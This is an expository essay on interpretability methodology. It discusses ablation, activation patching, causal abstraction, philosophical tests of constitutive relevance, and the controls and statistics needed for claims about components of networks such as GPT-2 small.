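Activations were clamped because freezing trained weights gave confusing results. When the first layer was frozen at its final weights from an earlier run, the second layer learned much faster if that run had started from the same random weights as the new network. Two first layers can represent the same information along different directions in activation space, and the second layer has to learn which directions to use.

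Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training signal instead. They trained language models with a billion parameters but didn't count the loss on tokens that the model could predict by copying earlier text. The ability to repeat random sequences dropped by 66 percent, and only one head ever became a strong match-and-attend head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But average accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, was 19.5 percent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6 percent.

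Strong copying therefore didn't have to develop first. But the ordinary model did use copying on these tasks, since some prompts contained an example with the same answer. Without such examples, its accuracy fell to 15.1 percent, while the altered model reached 22.1 percent.

### Linking a training result to the finished network

To connect the two kinds of result, a researcher has to intervene on the ordinary network as well, as Smithline and Mascioli did. Comparing mechanisms also helps. Dong and colleagues displayed the attention patterns of an induction circuit in their partly frozen network. Ablating the corresponding heads there and in a standard network would show whether both depend on such a circuit. The researcher should match the heads by function rather than position. On one recall task, Bektursun found that removing all four heads identified as important raised the error only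 from 0.05 to 0.07, apparently because retrained versions relied on other heads.

Another method is to transplant weights. Coser and colleagues took only the query and key weights from a self-pretrained one-layer network, set everything else to random values, and trained the resulting network on image labels. It reached 60.7 percent accuracy, compared with 60.3 percent when they transplanted every weight and 50.2 percent when they transplanted everything except the query and key weights. The benefit of self-pretraining therefore came from the query and key weights. In deeper networks, transplanting all the attention weights raised accuracy only to 53.2 percent, while adding the normalisation and embedding weights raised it to 71.4 percent. As with frozen weights, the effect of the attention weights depends on the vectors they receive.

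Activation patching can also link different stages of one training run. Şahin and colleagues copied the output of an early layer from a partly trained model into the same model at its random starting point. The highest score for induction-style attention rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that responded most were among the top five in the finished model. The increase is small, but it suggests that the random starting weights already favour certain heads.

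A transplant shows that certain weights are a good starting point for further training, but not that the finished network depends on them. To test for this dependence, a researcher could reset the query and key weights of an ordinary trained network to their initial random values, then measure performance immediately and again after retraining the other weights. The immediate drop in performance would show how much the network relied on what the query and key weights had learned, and the recovery would show how much the other weights could compensate after retraining. In the toy network, resetting a from 1 to 0 immediately halves the output, and retraining b from 1 to 2 restores it.

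## When does a causal result become an explanation of the mechanism?

Suppose ablating an attention head lowers the margin, even when the backup heads are frozen and the ablation doesn't push the model off-distribution. The head then matters to the answer, but we don't yet know why. It may compute something, such as which name occurs twice. It may only carry a result from one token position to another. Or it may add the same vector to the residual stream for every sentence, and later layers may fail without it.

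An invented network shows how well ablation can distinguish these cases. It receives two bits and should answer "yes" if they are equal. Component T outputs 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise. Component R copies T's output to the last position. Component K always outputs 1. The network answers "yes" if the outputs of R and K add up to more than 1.5. When both bits are 1, it answers "yes".

| What replaces the component's output | T (compares) | R (copies) | K (constant) |
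|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | no | no | no |
| Its average over the four possible inputs | no | no | yes |
| Its output when the bits are 1 and 0 | no | no | yes |

Zeroing gives the same result for all three, and the other two replacements distinguish only K from the others. Replacing outputs can never distinguish T from R, because the two always have the same output. They differ in what determines that output. If an experimenter holds T at 1 and changes one of the bits, R still outputs 1, so R cannot be comparing the bits.

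Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small looks mostly like a relay, since it copies a name that the S-inhibition heads have already done much to determine. But it also compares "Mary" with "John" when it divides its attention, and no earlier component makes that comparison for it, so the head helps compute the choice as well as transmitting the name.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Research from 2022 and 2023 shows why the difference matters. To find where GPT models store facts, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, restored one clean internal state at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. MLP layers in the middle of the network had large effects at the last token of the subject. The researchers then rewrote the weights of one such layer, which changed what the model said about the subject. This seemed to confirm that the fact had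 been stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that locating a fact with causal tracing did not help them choose which layer to edit. They could also change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little effect for that fact. Once they knew which layer an edit targeted, the tracing result added almost nothing to their predictions of whether the edit would work.

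One possible reason is that layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edit to a later layer can outweigh what earlier layers wrote. If earlier layers have written 3 points in favour of "Paris", an edit that makes a later layer write 5 points in favour of "Rome" changes the answer without changing whatever produced "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that it stored the original fact. Tracing has the opposite limitation, because it finds states through which restored information can reach the output, and those states may belong to a component like R.

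### When is a component part of a mechanism?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers seek what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation, which shows how a phenomenon arises from the organised causal interactions of parts. Only some parts of a system belong in such an explanation. Philosophers call the relation between these parts and the mechanism constitutive relevance.

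The best-known test for this relation is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver set out in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). According to Craver, three conditions together are enough to show that a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour of the whole:

1. The part is a part of the whole.
2. Some intervention on the part's activity changes the behaviour of the whole.
3. Some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity.

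The conditions are modeled on how neuroscientists work. They silence or stimulate a brain region and observe the animal's behavior, then record from the region while the animal performs a task. The last two conditions exclude different things. Stopping someone's heart prevents them from completing a word puzzle, but doing the puzzle barely changes the heartbeat, so the heart fails condition 3. Blood flow in the brain increases during the puzzle, but according to Craver, preventing the increase would not prevent the person from solving it, so the increase fails condition 2.

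Craver and his critics write about organisms and machines, not transformers, so applying their criteria to head 9.9 is an extrapolation. The head appears to meet them, since removing it together with the other two name movers lowers the margin, and it attends to the indirect object when the model reads a sentence from the task. A head would fail condition 3, as the heart does, if it added the same vector for every sentence, and would fail condition 2, as the blood flow does, if its output tracked the repeated name but had no effect on later layers.

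### The objection about wholes and parts

*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that nothing can meet condition 3. Under Woodward's definition, which Craver adopted, an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable the experimenter sets. But the behaviour of a whole can't change unless the behaviour of some part changes too. Most philosophers in this debate also hold that wholes and parts do not cause each other, so whatever changes the whole must reach the part by a separate route, which the definition rules out.

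Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Its cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and the tissue collapses. The touch causes the release, which is part of the folding rather than an effect of it. So neither the touch nor anything else that makes the plant fold is an intervention on the folding with respect to the potassium. Taken literally, Craver's test implies that no mechanism has any parts.

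The same objection applies to head 9.9, because "answering" as a whole never acts on the head. An experimenter changes how the model answers by giving it a different sentence. The new sentence changes the residual stream, which changes the head's output, which in turn helps to change the answer.

To repair the account, Baumgartner and Gebharter relax the definition of an intervention to allow for parts and wholes. They also require that a cause can change strictly before its effect, so parts and wholes do not count as causes of each other. Mutual manipulability alone is then weak evidence that the parts make up the whole, because a common cause such as the touch would also explain why folding and potassium change together. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add a criterion they call fat-handedness, which requires every intervention on the whole to affect at least one of the proposed parts.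 If researchers keep looking for an exception and never find one, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole, though this evidence is always inductive. The account also assumes that the experimenter has cancelled any compensation, which for head 9.9 would mean freezing the backup heads first.

### The 2021 revision

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by describing the behaviour of the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and a component is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between them. They replace the old conditions with four new ones, which are jointly sufficient:

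- With the input present, inhibiting the component changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the component produces the output.
- When the input produces the output, the component is active.
- The activity that the experimenter inhibits or stimulates is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range of values, as the activity that the input produces.

Each experiment acts on one stage of the process and measures another, so the conditions no longer require intervening on a whole to change its part.

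The last condition, which Craver and colleagues call matching, excludes misleading combinations of results. Stroking a worm's head with a hair makes a certain touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of that neuron can kill it. But stroking the worm doesn't kill the neuron. The two results involve different ranges of firing, so together they don't show that firing links the stroke to the neuron's death.

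For head 9.9, the experimenter would ablate the head on a sentence about Mary and John, copy its output into a run that calls for the other name, and record what the head does on an ordinary run. Matching excludes results that depend on off-distribution states. If the model predicts "Mary" only after someone multiplies the head's output by ten, the result doesn't count, because the head never produces such an output on ordinary sentences.

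Craver and colleagues stress that a part can fail these tests and still belong to the mechanism. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no visible effect. Pedalling a bicycle achieves nothing without the bottom bracket, which holds the spindle on which the pedals turn, but stimulating the bracket does not propel the bicycle. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups resemble the kidneys, while a head with a constant output resembles the bracket.

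### What the revision gives up

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that the new account has abandoned the aims of the old one. Craver wanted constitutive relevance to differ from causation, but lying between an input and an output is an ordinary causal relation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but does not treat it as a problem. It attributes the power of mechanistic explanations to researchers' good methods for studying complicated causal structures, rather than to a special relation between wholes and parts. That seems right for a forward pass, where every head operates between the prompt and the logits.

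A second criticism, which matters more in practice, is that the revised account can't exclude any component. Its conditions are only sufficient, so a component that fails them may still be part of the mechanism. In 2007, Craver used mutual manipulability to rule out blood flow as part of a cognitive mechanism, but the revised account offers no basis for doing so. A researcher therefore needs more than these conditions to claim that a circuit contains all and only the relevant heads.

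Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case that meets all four conditions even though the input never affects the output through the component. Their case uses abstract variables, but a language model version has a head H, another component W that is active whenever the input is present, and three sentence templates.

| Template | When H is active | When the model answers correctly | Experiment that succeeds |
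|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | H and W are both active | switching H off removes the right answer |
| 2 | only if an experimenter switches it on | H is active | switching H on produces the right answer |
| 3 | when the input is present | W is active | the input activates H, and the right answer appears |

Pooling the three results would wrongly place H between the input and the answer, because H does not respond to the input in templates 1 and 2, and the answer does not depend on H in template 3. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test that avoids this error. The experimenter stays within one template, holds W at the value it would have had anyway, changes the input, and checks whether the answer changes. For H, the answer never changes. In a transformer, this test amounts to path patching and is much easier to carry out than in a worm. The same error can arise when researchers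 combine ablation results from one set of prompts with patching results from another.

The bicycle bracket raises a different problem, because pedalling doesn't affect it and so it doesn't lie causally between pedalling and moving. If conditions that merely make the process possible also belong to the mechanism, then so does gravity. Craver's original account could exclude gravity because gravity isn't part of the bicycle, but the revision dropped the requirement that components be parts of the whole.

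Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling, which they first published in 2017. Mutual manipulability failed because no one can change the whole without changing some of its parts, and No De-Coupling starts from that fact. It counts a part as constitutively relevant if the part belongs to a minimal set in which every cause of the whole's behaviour, including any that researchers discover later, affects at least one member. Each kidney belongs to such a set, unlike the bracket.

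This theory can exclude components, but perhaps not many in a transformer. Suppose we measure the model's behaviour by the margin and list everything that writes to the residual stream at the last position. If we leave head 9.9 off the list, we can still change the margin by altering that head's output and freezing the rest, so the list has to include it. The same argument applies to nearly every other head, including those that do nothing useful on this task. To get a smaller set, we would have to count only some causes, such as changes to the input sentence.

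### Explaining what the component does

Even a perfect test of whether a component belongs to a mechanism would not show what the component does. In the two-bit network, T and R both pass the four conditions from 2021, yet one compares and the other copies. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly divides interpretability into two phases, first finding the circuit responsible for a behaviour and then assigning an understandable explanation to each of its components.

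The most developed theory of the second phase is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a standard for deciding whether a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network or just a plausible story. Put informally, the standard is this:

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping connects the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, and matched interventions on the two always give matched results.

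To apply it, researchers use interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results they predict in advance from the algorithm. They run the network on one input (the base), but replace the activations of the part that is supposed to correspond to a variable with its activations from another input (the source). They then make the same swap for the variable in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

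Two algorithms might explain how GPT-2 small handles the sentence about Mary and John. Algorithm A stores the repeated name and outputs the other one. Algorithm B stores whether the repeated name was mentioned first or second and outputs the name in the other position. Both give the right answer on every ordinary sentence. Suppose the base sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the combined output of the S-inhibition heads corresponds to the stored variable.

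| Source sentence | A stores | A predicts | B stores | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | John | first | John |
| John and Mary …, John gave | John | Mary | first | John |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | John | second | Mary |

Patching from the second or third source can distinguish the two algorithms, but patching from the first, the usual corrupted sentence in this task, can't. Ablating the S-inhibition heads would show only that the heads are necessary, which both algorithms imply. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point formally when they treat ablation as a test of a three-variable causal model, which can't describe what the component represents.

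Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. It is seldom 100 percent, so most real results are approximate abstractions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to an old question in the philosophy of science about whether an approximation can explain better than a more accurate causal account. Anyone who argues that it can would have to appeal to something beyond manipulation and control, such as simplicity.

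### When the mapping does the work

The definition requires that "some mapping" exist, so what satisfies it depends heavily on which mappings are allowed. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised this problem for naive theories of computation. They argued that such theories are trivial because, with enough freedom to match physical states to computational ones, a system can count as running almost any program. Many philosophers hoped that stricter causal requirements would solve the problem.

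In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that causal abstraction isn't enough to explain a network's mechanism unless researchers also restrict how they map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In the version they study, the experimenter uses a reversible function to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and translates the result back. If the function can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that gives the same outputs on ordinary inputs. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output can be produced by some activations.

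The reason is easiest to see with algorithm A. The activations in a middle layer usually still determine the whole sentence, so a sufficiently flexible function can compute the repeated name from them and store it in one coordinate. When the experimenter changes that coordinate, the reverse translation can produce activations that make the later layers output whatever algorithm A requires. The test then gives a perfect score even if the network itself never computes the repeated name.

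Sutter and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, they trained nonlinear mappings for Pythia models with random weights, and these mappings reached 100 percent accuracy. The smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. On a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, earlier researchers had found that the first layer was easier to match to the algorithm than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful mappings.

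Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, as DAS does. This assumes that networks represent information linearly, but there is evidence that they represent some concepts nonlinearly. A linear search can therefore miss a real variable, though allowing any mapping risks finding one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much nonlinearity to allow. They found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so a mapping's complexity may provide information that its accuracy score does not.

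### Many explanations of one network

Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, giving some 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, 159 mappings passed perfectly. The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network.

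Some of these explanations may be compatible. Suppose an XOR network has one unit that is active if at least one input is true and another that is active only if both are. We can describe the network as computing "OR but not AND", or as counting the true inputs and checking whether the count is one. The second description differs only in treating the two units as a single variable. But algorithms A and B conflict, because they imply different results for certain patches. We can't tell from the number of valid explanations how many conflict in this way.

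In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each of these five word sets in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

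The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways, because connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the copying. Repeated searches within one band even gave different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference in mechanism phantom specialization.

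The search method prunes one connection at a time, which probably explains much of the variation between circuits found with different prompts. When either of two connections is enough, as in an OR circuit, a slight change in the prompts can change which one the search keeps.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have found one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit search detected the difference. The tests behind the main result could still have missed a small advantage for circuits on their own band. The circuits also do not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so the models might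 treat rare words differently at that finer level.

How researchers score a circuit also affects whether they notice any of this. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. In this study, that raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Some differences between circuits are real. Franco, Rohr and colleagues used a tracing method that explains attention on single prompts, and found that circuits for the task with Mary and John fall into families that correspond to sentence templates. The templates differ in structure, such as the order of the names, so the model may well process them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that nobody has yet checked whether a circuit from one family would work equally well for another.

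### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Williams and colleagues think that there is no single correct way to divide up a network, just as biologists can explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one explanation, and in another explain the firing itself by describing the ion channels that open and close. On this view, researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best division for detecting deception may not be the best one for controlling outputs. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that researchers state the practical goals of their explanations, although they want to explore stricter criteria as well.

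In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite view, that a network has one underlying explanation of its behaviour on a given set of inputs, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. An explanation that matches only the network's outputs is behaviourally faithful. Their stricter sense of faithfulness also requires it to match the network's internal activations layer by layer.

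This rightly rules out algorithms that reach the right answer by steps the network doesn't take, but it doesn't fully settle which explanation to choose. The network's own code matches every activation exactly but doesn't help anyone understand the network, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compressed into a form that people can follow. There may be several good ways to compress the same computation, and once an explanation uses variables such as "the repeated name" instead of raw activations, someone again has to choose a mapping between the two.

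Several explanations can be correct at once if they describe different levels, or if their circuits differ only in which of two interchangeable connections they include. "Head 9.9 copies the indirect object" remains true whichever route from the S-inhibition heads a search keeps. But rival explanations at the same level can't both be right if they predict different answers to the same sentence. Suppose algorithm A predicts that swapping only the position of the repeated name will leave the answer unchanged, and algorithm B predicts that the swap will reverse it. A researcher who has tested only sentences on which A and B agree has found a component that matters, but has not yet explained what it does.

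## Which controls does a claim of necessity or sufficiency need?

If ablating head 9.9 makes GPT-2 small switch its answer from "Mary" to "John", the clean run is the only control needed to show that the answer on that sentence depended on the head's output. Researchers usually also want to claim that the head matters more than other heads, that it matters for this task in particular, that the damage comes from losing what the head computes, or that the result holds for untested sentences. Each of these claims needs a further comparison.

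### Removing something else of the same size

Removing almost any large part of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare a circuit with a random set of components from outside it, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / (accuracy of the intact model)

Suppose the intact model's accuracy is 90 percent, removing the circuit lowers it to 30 percent, and removing the random set lowers it to 75 percent. The necessity is then (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5, although removing the circuit cut accuracy by two thirds.

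By this measure, circuits of heads and MLP blocks clearly mattered for five of the six tasks. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which may perform computations that every task needs. A random set is therefore too weak a control for a claim about one task, and the researcher should also remove another task's circuit. The differences were much larger for circuits of individual neurons, at 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of these neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

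*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a case that passes both kinds of test. Removing four heads from the first layer of a trained transformer lowered its accuracy on a test task from 84.3 to 15.1 percent, while removing four other heads from that layer left accuracy at 84.7 percent. Both removals damaged general language modelling by similar amounts, raising the loss from 1.706 to 1.823 and 1.802 respectively, so general damage doesn't explain why the first four heads mattered for the task.

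Researchers also need to choose and test components on different data. If they pick the five heads with the largest measured effects out of 144, those effects are partly luck, so testing the heads on the same prompts would exaggerate them. Huang chose five heads of GPT-2 small using half of a set of 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which makes the word about a third less probable. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers as the chosen five. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five.

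Huang then subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic prompts from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, it fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). So the five heads matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter for copying in particular. These figures also average the effects of single heads, so they don't show what removing all five together would do.

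The choice of metric affected what these comparisons could detect. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic answers right, so its accuracy couldn't fall. It got 99.5 percent of the copying answers right, and a model that confident can lose a lot of probability on the right word without changing its answer. Log-probability registers changes in both cases.

### A disturbance of the same size

Two heads can count as equal in a random control even if ablating one changes the residual stream far more than ablating the other. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) instead matches its controls on the size of this change. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence of image patches through a running summary.

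Replacing a block's output with its average amounts to adding a vector to the stream, namely the average minus the actual output. For the comparison, Kousar and Zia left the block's output in place and added the same vector with its entries shuffled. For example, (3, 0, −1) might become (−1, 3, 0), which has the same length but points in a different direction. They defined

content effect = accuracy with the shuffled vector − accuracy with the block ablated

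They ran this test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and three sizes of MambaVision, with ten shuffles per block. In the smallest model, ablating one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled vectors did nearly the same damage. The average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the margin of ±0.10 points they had fixed before the main runs. For the block that an ordinary ablation study would have ranked as most important, ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and shuffled vectors lowered it by 1.29.

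To check that the test could detect content, Kousar and Zia ran it on two image classifiers that use only attention. Ablating a layer did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled disturbance in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. One reason for the contrast with MambaVision is that ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage. As a share of the damage, content effects were about 20 percent in the smallest MambaVision, 24 percent in Swin-T and 91 percent in DeiT-Small. The estimates also depended on the number of shuffles. For one block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

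The size of the drop from ablating one block is a poor guide to what that block computes, but these results don't show that MambaVision's blocks compute nothing useful. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest model caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled vectors that preserved the alignment between blocks.

An experiment that finds little or no effect needs a different control, one that checks whether the intervention worked. Kousar and Zia froze the settings that Mamba blocks normally compute from each image, and the smallest model lost only 0.79 points. This could mean that the model barely needs these settings or that the freezing code didn't work. To find out, they ran the code on a Mamba language model that needs such settings to copy repeated text. Its copying accuracy fell from 19 percent to zero, so the code worked.

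### Patterns in random networks

A scan of attention heads needs a correction for the number of heads tested. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect on a task, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate would still flag about seven of them. Brain scans can produce false positives in the same way. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

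Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has this problem and a deeper one. They recommend applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights and counting how often a random copy scores at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

One experiment tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The test was strict because the smallest possible p with 20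 copies is 1/21, or 0.048. If the probe on even one random copy was more accurate, the layer would miss the usual threshold of 0.05, so failing is weak evidence that training taught the layer nothing.

An ablation study can use the same control by repeating the whole search for a circuit on random networks. This would expose methods like the flexible mappings that found an algorithm in untrained Pythia models. But Méloux and colleagues call this control "a very low bar". The deeper problem is that several explanations can fit all the data equally well, as with the 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report uncertainty about the explanation itself, preregister their analyses, use standard measures of effect size, share recorded activations and combine results across studies.

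### What a score averages over

Even a simple score needs a stated population. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines it by two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions:

reported value = average score over inputs drawn from D and interventions drawn from Π

Asiaee compared a classifier of handwritten digits with a compressed version of it by swapping internal values between images in both networks and checking whether their answers still agreed. When each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, one compressed network agreed with the original in 99.0 percent of tests. With a 50 percent chance, it agreed in 68.9 percent. Each figure describes only the set of interventions produced by that swap probability.

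For activation patching, the score is the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The simplest error bounds require these limits, but the limits can hide cases where a patch makes the behaviour worse. If a patch scores −1 on one sentence and 1 on another, the average is 0 without the limits and 0.5 with them.

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred tests and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be wrong. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which have at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted 5 percent error among all possible stopping points. After n tests, the permitted error and the half-width of the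 interval are

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

half-width = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The δₙ add up to 0.05 over all n, so the researcher can stop at any point, but the interval is wider. After 2,000 tests, its half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version gives a much narrower interval when scores vary little. It is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each candidate value for the average. If a candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so the method rules out any candidate for which the stake has grown that much. For circuits in GPT-2 small, the interval's half-width was about 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

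Researchers may also want to focus their tests on interventions that seem likely to fail. Suppose one difficult kind of intervention makes up 10 percent of the population but 40 percent of the tests, and scores 0.2 on average, while the rest score 0.9. The unweighted test average is then 0.62, while the population average is 0.83. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each test by its probability in the population divided by its probability in the sample. The difficult tests get a weight of 0.25 and the others 1.5, which restores the average of 0.83. The method always draws some tests from the original population, which keeps the weights from becoming too large.

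On the task with Mary and John, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish that a circuit of 13 heads restored at least 90 percent of the clean behaviour on average, and 110 to establish the same for the three name movers alone. The estimated scores were 0.972 for the 13 heads and 0.964 for the name movers. Precise scores don't show which heads belong to the mechanism, and Asiaee says the method doesn't address that question.

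### Assumptions that more tests cannot check

The conclusion also rests on assumptions that a larger sample can't confirm. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching:

- The patched components cover all the causal pathways to the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
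- The metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

They examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Six papers discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. They judged that five papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions, and that three more partly did so.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A second audit found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but it adds very little evidence because its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether a paper has such a section.

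The three assumptions are still useful, but not every claim needs all of them. Calling 26 heads "the circuit" requires the first, but saying that head 9.9 was necessary on certain sentences does not, because that can be true even if other pathways exist. The tests for unnatural states address the second. If the claim is about recalling "Mary", the third can fail when a patch raises the margin only by lowering the logit for "John". Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, and number its assumptions. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

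### A worked claim

"Head H is necessary for task T" could mean many things. Suppose H is a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small and T is the task with Mary and John. A researcher could specify the following before running the test. The thresholds are invented.

| Part of the claim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Input set | 500 new sentences from the 15 templates, all answered correctly by the intact model and none used to choose H |
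| Replacement value | H's average output at the last position, over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names; later components respond |
| Metric | Share of sentences in which the margin becomes negative |
| Control group | The 59 other heads in layers 7 to 11, ablated one at a time in the same way |
| Second task | 500 copying prompts, with a matching average as the replacement value |
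| Prediction | H's ablation reverses at least 10 percent of answers, at most two control heads do as much damage, and the share on the copying task is less than half as large |

The claim fails if the whole 95 percent interval for the share of reversed answers is below 10 percent, if three or more control heads do as much damage as H, or if the copying task loses at least half as large a share of its answers. If ablating H reverses 14 percent of the answers, the interval runs from about 11 to 17 percent and the first prediction holds. If it reverses 12 percent, the interval runs from about 9 to 15 percent, and the result is inconclusive because the interval includes 10 percent.

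The control group has to be large enough for H's rank to reach p = 0.05. If H did more damage than all 11 other heads in its own layer, p would still be 1/12, or 0.083. With 59 controls, H can rank third and reach 0.05. The result would apply to these 15 templates, and a claim about English sentences in general would need new templates.

A failure would refute this claim, but H could still play a part in the task, since backup heads may replace it. *Thinking Sparks!* likewise treats a large drop after zeroing heads only as evidence of necessity "under complete removal".

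To test a claim of sufficiency, the researcher would restore H's clean output in corrupted runs and compare the effect with that of restoring other heads. These control heads should come from similar layers, because a late component can carry the results of many earlier ones.

### Exploring first, confirming later

Demands like these could slow a young field. Olah and Jermyn (2024) point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that early sciences are often qualitative. Biologists discovered cells many decades before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. Likewise, a researcher who notices an odd attention head may not yet know which metric or control group to use.

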